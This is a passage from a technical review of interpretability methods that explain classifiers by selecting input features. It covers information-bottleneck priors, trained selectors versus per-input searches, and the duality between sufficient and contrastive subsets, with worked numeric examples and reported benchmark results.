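Vo and colleagues add that similar inputs should have similar explanations, and that a network trained on the whole data set is more likely to provide them than separate searches, each of which depends on its own random sample of altered copies. Their method, AIM, trains one network to output LIME-style weights for every class at once. But consistent explanations are desirable only where the classifier is consistent too. If it treats two similar heartbeats alike for different reasons, a selector that gives both the same explanation is wrong about at least one of them. A second training run may also produce a different selector, which could explain the same heartbeat differently.

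The trained selector is at a disadvantage on unusual inputs because it minimises an average loss. If one recording in a thousand comes from a patient with a rare condition, failing on all of these recordings raises the average loss very little. A search run separately for each input queries the classifier on the unusual recording itself, so it can at least detect when a candidate subset fails to preserve the output. This difference follows from the two designs, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Bang and colleagues measured how much accuracy their selectors lose on rare inputs.

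Bang and colleagues applied their method, VIBI, to a classifier that predicts whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on immune cells, will bind to a given target. The classifier found 79% of the true bindings in the database it was trained on but only 40% in a second database. It did significantly better on receptors in the second database for which VIBI selected the same amino acids, in the same positions, as for a receptor in the first database with the same target. Bang and colleagues propose trusting the classifier's positive predictions when the selections match in this way. However, a match may only indicate that a receptor resembles the training data, in which case a direct measure of similarity would work as well. The experiment also doesn't test whether VIBI selected the right amino acids.

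After the selector proposes a subset, a user can run the original classifier on that subset alone and start a separate search if the predicted class changes. This check takes one extra evaluation and detects insufficient subsets, but not subsets that are larger than necessary.

### The early tests and their flaws

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial data sets, where they knew which features determined the label. In the first three, each input had ten random numbers. The label in the first data set depended on the product of the first two numbers, so neither was informative alone. In the second, it depended on the sum of the squares of the first four numbers, and in the third, on a more complicated formula with the same four. In the fourth, the value of the first feature determined whether the label depended on features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9. They trained a classifier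 on each data set, set k to the true number of relevant features, and checked how highly each method ranked those features for 10,000 inputs. L2X did better than the other methods on the third and fourth data sets. On the first, it tied with SHAP and DeepLIFT, a method that traces the output back through the network. Nearly every method succeeded on the second.

Their tests on real data asked whether the classifier kept its prediction when it received only the selected features:

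- For film reviews, ten words out of up to 400 preserved the predicted class in 90.8% of cases. With a second classifier, one sentence did so in about 85%.
- For images of the digits 3 and 8, four of 49 patches preserved it in 95.8% of cases.

With only two classes, guessing would be right about half the time, and Chen and colleagues give no figure for randomly chosen words or patches. They also showed the ten words to people recruited online, whose judgement of the review matched the classifier's in 84.4% of 500 cases. For people who read the whole review, the figure was 83.3%.

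Bang and colleagues repeated the human test with a different classifier, five words per review, and only reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. The workers' answers matched the classifier for 44.7% of VIBI's explanations, 35.6% of L2X's and 33.8% of LIME's. The workers could answer positive, negative or neutral, so random answers would match a third of the time, and L2X and LIME were barely above that. L2X's fall from 84.4% to 35.6% shows how much such results depend on the set-up. The test also measures whether the words convey a sentiment to people, not whether the classifier relied on them. For digits, 16 graduate students rated the selected patches from 0 to 5. VIBI averaged 3.53, L2X 1.94, and a smoothed map of gradients 3.45.

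Similarly, the artificial tests don't show directly which features the classifier used. Chen and colleagues knew which features generated the labels, and inferred from the classifier's low error rate that it used the same ones. The tests also supplied the correct k, which nobody knows for a real recording.

Senetaire and colleagues found another weakness in replacing removed features with zeros. They varied the replacement constant from −10 to 9 on an artificial data set with a switch, in which five of eleven features mattered for each input. Both the accuracy and the choice of features got sharply worse when the constant was outside the range from −1 to 1. Most features in the L2X tests were centred on zero, so zero happened to work well there.

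In a harder test, they placed a handwritten digit and a picture of a garment side by side, with the digit as the label, so any pixel selected from the garment's side was a mistake. When the selector kept about a tenth of the pixels, filling the gaps with random plausible values led to fewer of these mistakes than filling them with zeros. LIME and SHAP also made more of these mistakes than random filling did, but they were explaining a separately trained classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between trained selectors and per-input methods. In a third experiment, on whether a face in a photograph is smiling, random filling did about as well as filling with a constant.

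## What does the prior do, and what changes when it is learned?

The loss uses a prior r(z) in place of the unknown p(z), and a poor fit makes the penalty too large. This excess changes with the selector, so training pushes it down along with the information. With a fixed prior over masks, the subsets often stay small because of this excess.

### Splitting the penalty in two

For any input x and masked input z,

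log[p(z|x)/r(z)] = log[p(z|x)/p(z)] + log[p(z)/r(z)].

Averaged over all inputs and masks, the left side is the penalty and the first term on the right is I(X;Z). The last term doesn't involve x, so its average is simply the KL divergence of p(z) from r(z):

E[D(p(z|x)‖r(z))] = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z)).

The second part is the overcharge. It is zero only if the prior matches the actual frequencies.

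Suppose a selector keeps a feature with probability 0.9 on half of the inputs and 0.1 on the other half, so it keeps the feature half of the time overall. To keep the arithmetic simple, let z be only the mask entry, without the feature's value. The entry indicates which half the input belongs to with a 10% error rate, so it carries 0.53 bits (0.368 nats) of information about the input, like the earlier copy of a fair label. The table shows the penalty under three priors.

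| Prior rate | Charge where the selector mostly keeps the feature | Charge where it mostly drops it | Average charge | Overcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.794 | 0.116 | 0.455 | 0.087 |
| 0.1 | 1.758 | 0 | 0.879 | 0.511 |

With a prior rate of 0.5, the average penalty exactly equals the information, but the selector is penalized as much for mostly dropping the feature as for mostly keeping it. A rate of 0.1 more than doubles the average penalty, and the entire penalty falls on inputs where the selector mostly keeps the feature. The selector can reduce this penalty by keeping the feature less often.

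### A fixed sparse rate is a price per feature

The effect of a fixed prior rate π, such as the one Paranjape and colleagues use for sentences, is easiest to see once the selector's probabilities have all reached 0 or 1. The penalty for keeping k of d features is then

d ln[1/(1 − π)] + k ln[(1 − π)/π].

The first part is the same for every mask. The second adds ln[(1 − π)/π] for each feature kept, which the loss multiplies by β. This penalty per feature is 2.20β at π = 0.1 and 4.60β at π = 0.01. It is zero at π = 0.5 and negative above 0.5, where it favours keeping features.

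For such a selector, the penalty works like λ in INVASE. A prior rate of 0.1 with β = 0.023 gives the same penalty for each selected feature as λ = 0.05. Only the product β ln[(1 − π)/π] affects which mask is best, so π and β are not separate controls.

While the probabilities are still between 0 and 1, the penalty is lowest when each equals π. In a text of 20 sentences with π = 0.2, the penalty pulls the expected number of selected sentences towards four, whatever the text contains. Only the prediction loss can push that number away from four for a particular text.

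### Learning the rate

Training can also adjust the prior while keeping it the same for all inputs. I(X;Z) doesn't depend on the prior, so the best prior is p(z), which has no overcharge. In the example, a prior that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.5, and the average charge falls from 0.879 to 0.368 nats.

The learned prior gives a better estimate of the information in the mask, but it no longer limits the size of the subset. If a selector always keeps every feature, its mask never changes and so carries no information about the input. A prior with a fixed rate of 0.1 still gives a penalty of 2.30 nats per feature. If the rate is learned, it rises to 1 and the penalty falls to zero. A method that learns the rate and penalises only the mask therefore needs a separate limit on size.

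Even a learned prior may overestimate the information a mask carries, because most of these priors treat features as independent. Suppose the input fully determines whether a selector keeps or drops two neighbouring readings of a heart trace, and the selector keeps both on half of the inputs and drops both on the other half. The two mask entries jointly carry 0.693 nats, but the penalty under an independent prior is 1.386 nats, even with the best rate for each reading. The penalty is therefore no lower for unbroken stretches than for scattered readings, although unbroken stretches are easier for a cardiologist to read and take less information to specify.

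### A prior that depends on part of the input

A prior can also vary with some part C of the input. Repeating the derivation for each value of C gives

E[D(p(z|x)‖r(z|c))] = I(X;Z|C) + E[D(p(z|c)‖r(z|c))].

The penalty is now an upper bound only on I(X;Z|C), the information that z carries about the input beyond what C provides. In the example, suppose C indicates which half of the inputs the current input belongs to. The prior can then use a rate of 0.9 for one half and 0.1 for the other, and the penalty falls to zero, even though the mask still carries 0.368 nats about the input.

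If C is the whole input, I(X;Z|C) is zero for every selector. A sufficiently flexible prior can then copy the selector's probabilities, which makes the penalty zero however many features the selector keeps. A learned prior's input therefore matters a great deal, including in *InfoCons*, which uses a learnable prior for 3D scans.

Making the prior depend on C is reasonable if the reader of the explanation also gets C. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in IB-Forecast, a forecasting model that produces its own explanations. One of the paper's data sets contains hourly temperature and load readings from an electrical transformer. For each series of readings, C consists of the mean and spread of the last 96 readings, a learned daily profile, and the position in the daily cycle. The model rescales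 the readings and subtracts the profile, then divides the remaining deviations into patches of 12. One network chooses which patches to keep, and another forecasts from those patches alone. The model sets the deviations in dropped patches to zero, as if those readings had followed the daily profile.

Zheng and colleagues prove that giving C to the reader saves exactly I(C;Z), where Z is the mask and the deviations it keeps. Without C, an explanation would have to use some of its information to repeat the level and the daily cycle. Consistent with this, when they removed the daily profile in one experiment, the share of patches kept rose from 13.6% to 24.2%, and the forecast error rose by 10%.

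They describe their prior over the mask as sparse but set its rate to 0.5, at which the prior penalises keeping a feature no more than dropping it. A separate term in the loss limits how much of the input is kept by penalising any gap between the average keep probability and a target of 20%. Without this term, the model kept every patch, probably because the finished model keeps any patch with a probability above 0.5, and a probability just above 0.5 adds almost no penalty under this prior. With the term, the model used 13 to 20% of its input on three data sets, and its squared error was at most 3.5% higher than when it used the whole input.

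The explanation depends on C because the mean and spread are computed from all 96 readings, including those in dropped patches. A spike in a dropped patch can therefore still shift the forecast. The dropped patches have no effect only if C stays fixed.

### Noise fitted to a layer's activations

The priors above mostly concern masks. A prior over noisy features also charges for the values that get through. *Restricting the Flow* introduced the best-known method of this kind, IBA (information bottleneck attribution), for image classifiers. IBA adds noise to the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. It gives each activation R a value λ between 0 and 1 and replaces R with

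Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

The noise ε follows a normal distribution with the mean μ and standard deviation σ that the activation has in practice. The prior is the same normal distribution and treats all activations as independent. An activation that IBA replaces entirely with noise therefore matches the prior and costs nothing. For other values of λ, the charge in nats is

−ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²(R − μ)²/σ²]/2 − 1/2.

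At λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.32 nats for an activation at its mean and 0.82 nats for one two standard deviations away. Unlike a mask penalty, it is larger for unusual values. It grows to infinity as λ approaches 1, so some noise always remains.

To produce a map, IBA adds up the KL divergences at each position in the layer and enlarges the result to the image's size. One version searches for the best λ values for each image separately, in ten steps with ten noisy copies each. The other trains a network on many images to output the λ values directly.

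*Restricting the Flow* tested both on 11,849 photographs in which people had drawn a box around the main object. If the box contained n pixels, a method's score was the share of the n pixels it ranked highest that fell inside the box.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| IBA, separate search for each image | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, trained network | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| Best other method | 0.468 | 0.441 |
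| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 |

On both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two standard image classifiers, the separate search beat the best other method by 0.152, while the trained network roughly matched that method. The paper recommends the separate search. Both versions use the same prior and kind of noise, so the gap between them suggests how much a trained network can lose in exchange for speed. But the test counts any background pixel as a mistake, even if the classifier relied on it.

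The same prior works to some extent for text. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* applied IBA to the ninth layer of BERT, a language model, and removed the 11% of words and word pieces with the highest scores. For film reviews, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for Integrated Gradients. For news articles, IBA did worse, with a fall of 0.029 compared with 0.036 for Integrated Gradients. Layers 1, 8 and 9 gave more meaningful scores than the others.

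### What a score of zero guarantees

*Restricting the Flow* claims that the classifier doesn't need regions with scores close to zero. The identity supports part of this claim. Neither the information nor the overcharge can be negative, so if the average charge for a region is exactly zero, no information from it gets through the bottleneck. If the classifier still predicts the class, it doesn't need that region.

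The second condition is essential because a score of zero is informative only if the prediction holds after the noise is added. When β is very large, IBA replaces everything with noise, so every region scores zero and the probability of the correct class also falls to zero.

The guarantee also doesn't cover scores close to zero, and the bound gives no threshold below which a score is safe to ignore. For example, 10,000 activations with a score of 0.001 bits each could together carry up to ten bits, while a yes-or-no output carries at most one.

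A region that scores exactly zero isn't needed for the prediction, but the paper notes that the classifier may still use it when no noise is present. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, either of which is enough for the class "dog". IBA can let one dog through and score the other at zero, although the classifier normally uses both. Removing both dogs would probably change the prediction.

The bottleneck also acts on activations rather than pixels. Each activation in a middle layer depends on a wider patch of the image than the spot the map assigns to it. Pixels in a region that scores zero can therefore still affect the output through neighbouring activations.

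### Moving the bottleneck to the pixels

Putting the noise on the pixels would avoid this last problem, but the normal prior fits less well there. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that IBA overestimates the information more as it moves from deeper layers towards the input, so the search adds too much noise. In their example, a broom, the object that matters for the prediction, gradually disappears from the map.

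Their method, InputIBA, builds a prior for the pixels in two steps. It first runs IBA on a deep layer, where the normal prior fits reasonably well. It then trains a small generative model to find a pixel mask g that has the same effect on that layer as IBA's noise. In a third step, it searches for the final pixel mask Λ, using a prior that depends on g. For a pixel two standard deviations from its mean and Λ = 0.5, their formula gives the following charges:

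| Value of g for the pixel | Charge in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 |

When g is 0, the formula is the same as IBA's. When g is 1, the charge is zero for every value of Λ.

Zhang and colleagues present this prior as a better approximation of p(z). But it depends on the image being explained, through both g and the pixel values, so the penalty is no longer an upper bound on the information about the pixels. It measures only what Λ lets through beyond what g already let through. If the first two steps wrongly give an irrelevant pixel a g of 1, the penalty can't remove that pixel in the third step.

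Zhang and colleagues measured how well the scores concentrate inside the box around the object, at many thresholds. InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356 and Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method, 0.421. Guided Backpropagation's score casts doubt on the test, since they cite evidence that this method reconstructs the image instead of explaining the prediction. InputIBA takes 24 seconds per image on one graphics card. Unlike IBA, it can be used on networks whose layers don't preserve the layout of the input. On a recurrent network for film reviews, IBA gave high scores to every word of an example, while InputIBA singled out relevant ones.

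Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, also add noise to pixels but don't specify a prior. They replace the KL penalty with the average logarithm of each pixel's signal-to-noise ratio. They justify this with a known theorem that, for normal noise, information grows with the signal-to-noise ratio at a rate equal to half the smallest possible error in reconstructing the original from the noisy version. Lowering any pixel's ratio therefore lowers the information.

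However, two sets of ratios with the same average logarithm can let through different amounts of information. For two independent, normally distributed pixels with a variance of 1, the total information is 0.69 nats if both ratios are 1. If one ratio is 100 and the other is 0.01, the average logarithm is the same, but the total is 2.31 nats. As the ratio of an almost pure-noise pixel falls further, the penalty also keeps falling at the same rate, although hardly any information remains to remove, whereas a KL penalty can't fall below zero.

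After the search, Chen and colleagues use a second network, a denoiser, to estimate how much information each pixel provides. Its reconstruction error depends on which pixel values are usual, so the denoiser serves much the same purpose as a learned prior, without assuming that pixels follow a normal distribution. They report that less than 3% of the pixel values were enough to restore the required confidence in the prediction, compared with at least 13% for other methods. This test fills the rest of the image with noise, as their search does, which may favour their method over those that don't use noise, such as Integrated Gradients.

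### Several layers, and a different weight for each input

IBA's user has to choose a layer, and the choice changes the map. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a photograph of a cannon. The map from an early layer highlights the barrel, while maps from two later layers highlight the top and the bottom of the wheels. No single layer gave the best map for most images.

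CoIBA, the method of Hong and colleagues, adds noise in a series of layers. It uses one value of λ for each square patch of the image and shares it across the layers, but each layer has its own normal prior, fitted as in IBA. Penalising every layer separately would require a separate β for each, so CoIBA penalises only the information that passes the first bottleneck, which they treat as an upper bound on the average for all the layers.

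The rule that processing can't create information doesn't fully justify this step. It implies that later layers can't contain more information about the original activations than the first bottleneck lets through. But it doesn't bound the average in question, which measures the information each bottleneck carries about the one before it, including information about noise added earlier. The evidence for the simplification is experimental. On one network, CoIBA identified important pixels better with the single penalty than with the sum over layers.

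Hong and colleagues tested CoIBA by adding or removing pixels in order of their scores and measuring the area under the curve of the classifier's output. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, CoIBA scored 62.58 for adding pixels, where higher is better, and IBA scored 59.06. For removing pixels, where lower is better, CoIBA scored 13.01 and IBA scored 17.23. CoIBA also had the best results on the other nine networks tested. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images for which the important parts are known, CoIBA's overall score was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for IBA and only slightly above the 0.88 of the best non-bottleneck methods.

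*TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026) varies the weight of the loss's prediction term from one input to the next. It explains models that judge how well an image and a caption match, and it uses the caption as the target when explaining the image. If the caption is wrong, an ordinary bottleneck still favours image regions that fit it. TIB therefore trains a small network to predict a variance for each image-caption pair, which is meant to be high when the caption is an unreliable guide to the image, and divides the prediction term by this variance. A further term stops the variance from growing without limit.

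Dividing the prediction term by 4 shifts the balance of the loss as much as multiplying β by 4. TIB therefore learns a separate effective β for each pair, while the prior stays the same for all of them. An adjustment that stabilises training weakens this effect. The variance also sets the strength of the noise, which can make the penalty too large. If the prior has a variance of 1 and a pair has a variance of 4, a feature that TIB replaces entirely with noise still incurs a penalty of 0.81 nats, although it transmits no information.

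Huang and colleagues measured how much the highlighted region overlapped the correct one in a data set of photographs with described objects. They compared the results with those of M2IB, an earlier bottleneck method for the same kind of model.

| Caption | TIB (%) | M2IB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.26 | 14.20 |
| Incomplete or selective | 14.21 | 11.76 |
| Altered | 11.83 | 8.73 |

TIB's lead is largest for altered captions, as its design would suggest. But it also leads by about two points when the caption is correct, so better handling of mismatches can't be the whole explanation. On a measure of how often the highlighted content raises the model's confidence, fixing the variance at one value lowered the results by 4.19 points for correct captions and 4.05 points for altered ones.

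### Priors about where a model should look

"Prior" can also mean human knowledge about which parts of an input ought to matter, as it does in *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The priors in that paper are boxes around objects in photographs, or the button that an AI agent should click on a screen. During training, the method ranks the regions of each input by how well they preserve the prediction when kept and how much they weaken it when removed. The loss penalizes the top region's contribution if that region lies outside the box. It also penalizes whatever lower-ranked regions outside the box add.

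This procedure changes the model so that it relies more on the intended evidence. The boxes serve as incomplete guidance, and overlap with a box is not taken as proof of what caused a prediction. A prior in a bottleneck method, by contrast, changes only the explanation, not the classifier.

Confusing the two could therefore hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose a heartbeat classifier relies on an artefact from a loose electrode, although the QRS complex alone would be nearly enough for the same prediction. A cardiologist might set the prior rate to 0.5 inside the QRS complex and 0.01 elsewhere, because the classifier should rely on the QRS complex. Selecting a reading inside it would then leave the penalty unchanged, while selecting a reading of the artefact would raise the penalty by 4.60β. The selector could choose the QRS complex, and the explanation would look medically sound even though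 the classifier was relying on the artefact.

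## If a subset preserves the prediction, does removing it change the prediction?

Removing a subset that preserves the prediction does not necessarily change the prediction. In the earlier photograph of two dogs, one dog is enough to preserve the class, but if it is removed, the other dog still preserves it. A deletion test, which removes the selected features and measures how the output changes, would then find little effect. The usual bottleneck objective rewards only preservation, so it does not rule out such a subset.

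### OR, AND and majority

Three small classifiers show how the two kinds of subset can differ. Each feature is 0 or 1, the input is all ones, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The OR classifier returns class 1 if at least one of its two features is 1, the AND classifier if both of its two features are, and the majority classifier if at least two of its three features are.

| Classifier | Smallest subsets that preserve class 1 | Smallest subsets whose removal changes it | Smallest subsets that do both |
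|---|---|---|---|
| OR | {1}, {2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| AND | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} | {1, 2} |
| Majority | Any two features | Any two features | Any two features |

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example that resembles AND. A good hate speech detector should flag "I hate women". The word "women" alone shouldn't trigger it, but replacing it should change the prediction, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech.

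A preservation objective can be applied to OR with the classifier itself as the predictor and a penalty of 0.05 for each feature kept. Keeping one feature gives a prediction loss of zero and a total of 0.05, while keeping both gives a total of 0.10. The objective therefore selects one feature, and removing it leaves the class at 1. No other positive penalty would make the objective select both features, because the second adds to the total without improving the prediction. With AND, the objective selects both features if the penalty is low enough. Removing both changes the class, but removing either one would have been enough.

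### How one kind of subset determines the other

Under strict definitions, a full list of the sufficient subsets determines all the contrastive ones. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every subset in a list, and it is minimal if dropping any of its features would make it miss one of those subsets. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) showed that the minimal contrastive subsets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient subsets, and vice versa. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces the result to earlier work on diagnosing faulty systems. In the majority example, the minimal sufficient subsets are the three pairs of features. Any single feature misses one of the pairs, but any two features hit all three, so the pairs are also the minimal contrastive subsets.

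If a set of features doesn't overlap some sufficient subset, changing the features in the set leaves that subset intact, so the class can't change. If the set overlaps every minimal sufficient subset, the features outside it don't contain a sufficient subset, so some change to the features in the set must alter the class.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) states the conditions for the duality. A sufficient subset must be strictly sufficient, preserving the prediction for every possible value of the other features, whereas a contrastive subset needs only one combination of new values that changes the class. "Minimal" means only that nothing in the subset is superfluous. The duality also requires the complete list of minimal sufficient subsets, but a selector usually returns just one subset. Even if that subset is strictly sufficient, the user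 learns only that every contrastive subset contains at least one of its features.

Their example is a classifier that returns 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1 or if feature 3 is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), which has class 0, the only minimal sufficient subset is {2, 3}, and the minimal contrastive subsets are {2} and {3}. But removing either feature by setting it to 0 would have no effect, since both are already 0.

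With a single fixed replacement value, the duality can fail. Suppose removed features are set to 0, and a classifier with three features returns class A for (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and class B for everything else. For the input (1, 1, 1), keeping only feature 1 preserves class A, and removing only feature 2 changes it to B, yet these two subsets share no feature. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove that every sufficient subset overlaps every contrastive one if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that restoring more of the input never undoes the prediction. They also show that image classifiers are not monotonic. In one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for the class "ladybug", but restoring at most 20 more pixels changed the class to a young newt.

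*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proves a similar result for approximate definitions. It defines a subset as sufficient if keeping only that subset gives an output within ε of the original, and necessary if removing it gives an output within ε of the output with all features removed. Suppose the original output is 0.9, the output with all features removed is 0.1, and adding features to a sufficient subset always keeps the output within ε of 0.9. If a sufficient subset and a necessary subset had no feature in common, removing the necessary one would leave the sufficient one intact, so the output would have to be within ε of both 0.9 and 0.1. That is impossible if ε is below 0.4, so in that case the two subsets must share at least one feature.

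### The deletion and preservation games

Both goals appear in Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, as two separate searches for a soft mask. The preservation game looks for the smallest part of an image that keeps the class score high, and the deletion game for the smallest part whose removal makes it drop. They minimise, respectively,

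λ × (amount kept) − (class score of what is left)

and

λ × (amount removed) + (class score of what is left).

For OR with λ = 0.1, the preservation loss is 0 if the mask keeps nothing, −0.9 if it keeps one feature and −0.8 if it keeps both, so keeping one is best. The deletion loss is 1 if the mask removes nothing, 1.1 if it removes one feature and 0.2 if it removes both. Removing both is best, but a search that removes one feature at a time would remove nothing, because the first removal raises the loss. Fong and Vedaldi start their search with a central disc large enough to suppress the score by 99%.

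They describe some of the regions they found with the deletion game, such as the face of a Pekinese dog, as "minimally sufficient". But a region whose deletion changes the prediction isn't necessarily sufficient for it. With AND, removing one feature changes the class, but that feature alone isn't enough to produce it.

The deletion game can also fail because the lowest loss may come from an unnatural pattern that disrupts the network's prediction, not from removing evidence. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's failed examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp artefacts to the sky and left the pole in place. To discourage such patterns, Fong and Vedaldi search for a coarse, smooth mask, shift it slightly at random, and blur the image instead of replacing pixels with a constant.

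### Optimising both sides at once

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, combine the two games in a method called MaRC. For each input, MaRC searches for a mask that minimises

−log p(class | selected part) + log p(class | remaining part) + size penalty,

plus a term that favours unbroken stretches. They tested it on film reviews by removing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the words, and averaging the fall in the probability of the correct class. A second measure kept only those words and removed the rest.

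| Method | Fall after removing the top words (higher is better) | Fall after keeping only the top words (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| MaRC without the term for the remaining part | 0.304 | 0.052 |
| MaRC without the size penalty | 0.266 | 0.120 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.728 | −0.015 |

Leaving out the term for the remaining part of the input cut the effect of removing the selected words by about 40%, while those words still preserved the prediction almost as well. This is direct evidence that an objective based on preservation can miss much of what matters for removal. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and records how the output changes, did better than MaRC on both measures. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to how closely the sampling resembles the test. MaRC's selections agreed better with passages that people had marked as reasons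 for the label, but MaRC can take two to three minutes per review.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) presents DoRaR, which trains a selector instead of running a new search for each input. One generative network rebuilds a full image from the selected features, and another rebuilds one from the remaining features. The original classifier then receives both images. The selector learns to make the first image easy to classify and the second hard, while each generative network learns to make its own image as easy to classify as possible.

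Qin and colleagues compared DoRaR with VIBI and REAL-X, two methods that train only for preservation, on handwritten digits divided into 49 patches. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the rebuilt images.

| Method | From 4 selected patches (%) | From the other 45 (%) | From 24 selected patches (%) | From the other 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBI | 72.0 | 88.0 | 89.6 | 40.1 |
| REAL-X | 80.7 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 72.8 |
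| DoRaR | 81.3 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 13.0 |

Two subsets can preserve a prediction equally well even though removing them has very different effects. With 24 patches, REAL-X and DoRaR preserve the prediction equally well. But accuracy is still 72.8% on the patches that REAL-X leaves out, compared with 13.0% on those that DoRaR leaves out, which is close to guessing among ten digits.

These figures also give a minimum for how often the selected patches are enough for the right answer but removing them doesn't change it. With four patches, DoRaR's accuracies of 81.3% and 88.2% add up to 169.5%, so both the selected patches and the other 45 led to the right answer for at least 69.5% of the digits. For VIBI, the minimum is 60%. Even a method that trains for both goals can't do much about this with such a small subset, because a digit has too many strokes that can replace one another. DoRaR also gives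 the remaining patches a weight of only 4/49 at this size.

The test may favour DoRaR, because it rebuilds images in the same way as DoRaR's training. Its results also depend on the quality of the rebuilt images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the classifier was 95% accurate on the originals. Removing just 64 of the 1,024 pixels and rebuilding the images lowered accuracy to about 50% for every method, so most of that fall probably came from the rebuilding.

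Qin and colleagues also altered 16 points in recordings of mouse movements so that only those points distinguished two classes. Of the points DoRaR selected, 76.5% were among the 16, compared with 25.4% for REAL-X. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input and optimises neither goal, reached 79.2%.

### From 4% of an image to more than half

Kelly and Chockler call a subset complete if keeping only that subset preserves the class, removing it changes the class, and no smaller subset within it does both. Finding one exactly is intractable in general, so they approximate it. Their algorithm ranks the pixels by estimated influence, then adds them in that order to a blank image while removing them from the original. It stops when the classifier gives the filled-in image the original class with enough confidence and no longer gives that class to the image with pixels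 removed.

Across three image classifiers and three data sets, the sufficient subsets averaged about 4% of the image. A stricter type of complete subset, which must also reproduce the classifier's original confidence, took up about 53%. The removal requirement explains only part of this gap, since some of the extra pixels only adjust the confidence. For a photograph of a washbasin, the original confidence was 0.60. A very small sufficient subset gave the right class with a confidence of only 0.04, and a complete subset gave 0.757. To bring the confidence back down to 0.60, the subset had to cover 82% of the image.

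Kelly and Chockler don't report how often a sufficient subset was also contrastive. The subset sizes also depend on the ranking. The average sufficient subset grew from 4% to 14% of the image when the ranking came from LIME instead of their own method.

The size of the complete subset also depends on what counts as a changed prediction. Removing the complete subset from a photograph of a colobus monkey changed the predicted class to guenon, another monkey. The selected region, around the muzzle, explains why the classifier chose colobus over guenon, but not why it chose a monkey class. A classifier with a single class for monkeys might have required removing a much larger region.

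A complete subset also doesn't show whether its features can replace each other or are all needed. In the table of small classifiers, it is {1, 2} for both OR, where either feature is enough, and AND, where both are needed. To tell these cases apart, a user has to see the sufficient and contrastive subsets separately.

### Two meanings of "comprehensive"

The literature uses "comprehensive" for both properties. Bang and colleagues call a VIBI explanation comprehensive if it is highly informative about the classifier's output. In work on text, such as Brinner and Zarrieß's, an explanation is comprehensive if the remaining words are not enough to infer the label. Balkır and colleagues note that authors often use the term in place of "necessity". For OR, one feature is fully comprehensive in VIBI's sense and not at all comprehensive in the other, so readers need to know which property a comprehensiveness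 score measures before they can interpret it.

### Training for removal alone

A bottleneck objective can target removal directly by penalising what the remaining features reveal. If R is the input without the selected features, the loss is

I(Y;R) + β I(X;Z).

The first term falls as the selection removes more information about the output. If β is too small, the easiest solution is to select the entire input, because that leaves no input from which to predict the output.

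Redundant features make β hard to set. Suppose any one of 20 neighbouring readings in a heart trace is enough to predict the class, and a deletion game has a penalty of λ for each reading removed. The class score falls from 1 to 0 only when all 20 are gone. At λ = 0.04, the penalty for removing all 20 is 0.8, less than the drop in the score, so the best choice is to remove them. At λ = 0.06, the penalty is 1.2, so the best choice is to remove nothing. The explanation is therefore either the whole stretch or empty, whereas the best choice in the preservation game is a single reading at both values of λ.

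Using the logarithm of the probability, as MaRC does, creates another incentive to select too much of the input. Lowering the probability of the class given the rest of the input from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the loss by 4.6 nats, as much as raising its probability given the selected part from 0.01 to 1. But the class was already very unlikely at 0.01, so the extra features selected to lower the probability further may add little to the explanation.

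Sometimes no removal changes the prediction. If a heartbeat classifier labels a trace of zeros "normal", then replacing all 288 readings of a normal beat with zeros leaves its class unchanged. Under that replacement, the empty subset is sufficient, and even the full input isn't contrastive.

A predictor's loss gives only a lower bound on the information its input carries about the class. This makes preservation safe to optimise, because raising the bound guarantees that the selected subset carries at least that much information. For the remaining features, the goal is to lower the information, but a low bound doesn't guarantee that little is left, because a weak predictor may have missed it. DoRaR's second generative network reduces this risk by learning to exploit the remaining features, but a stronger network might still recover the class from them.

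## What counts as removing an input?

A network that classifies heartbeats of 288 readings needs exactly 288 numbers, so nobody can give it a trace with a hole in it. Something has to take the place of the removed readings, and the rule that supplies it is the removal operator. If m is the mask, x the input and v the filling, the classifier receives

m × x + (1 − m) × v

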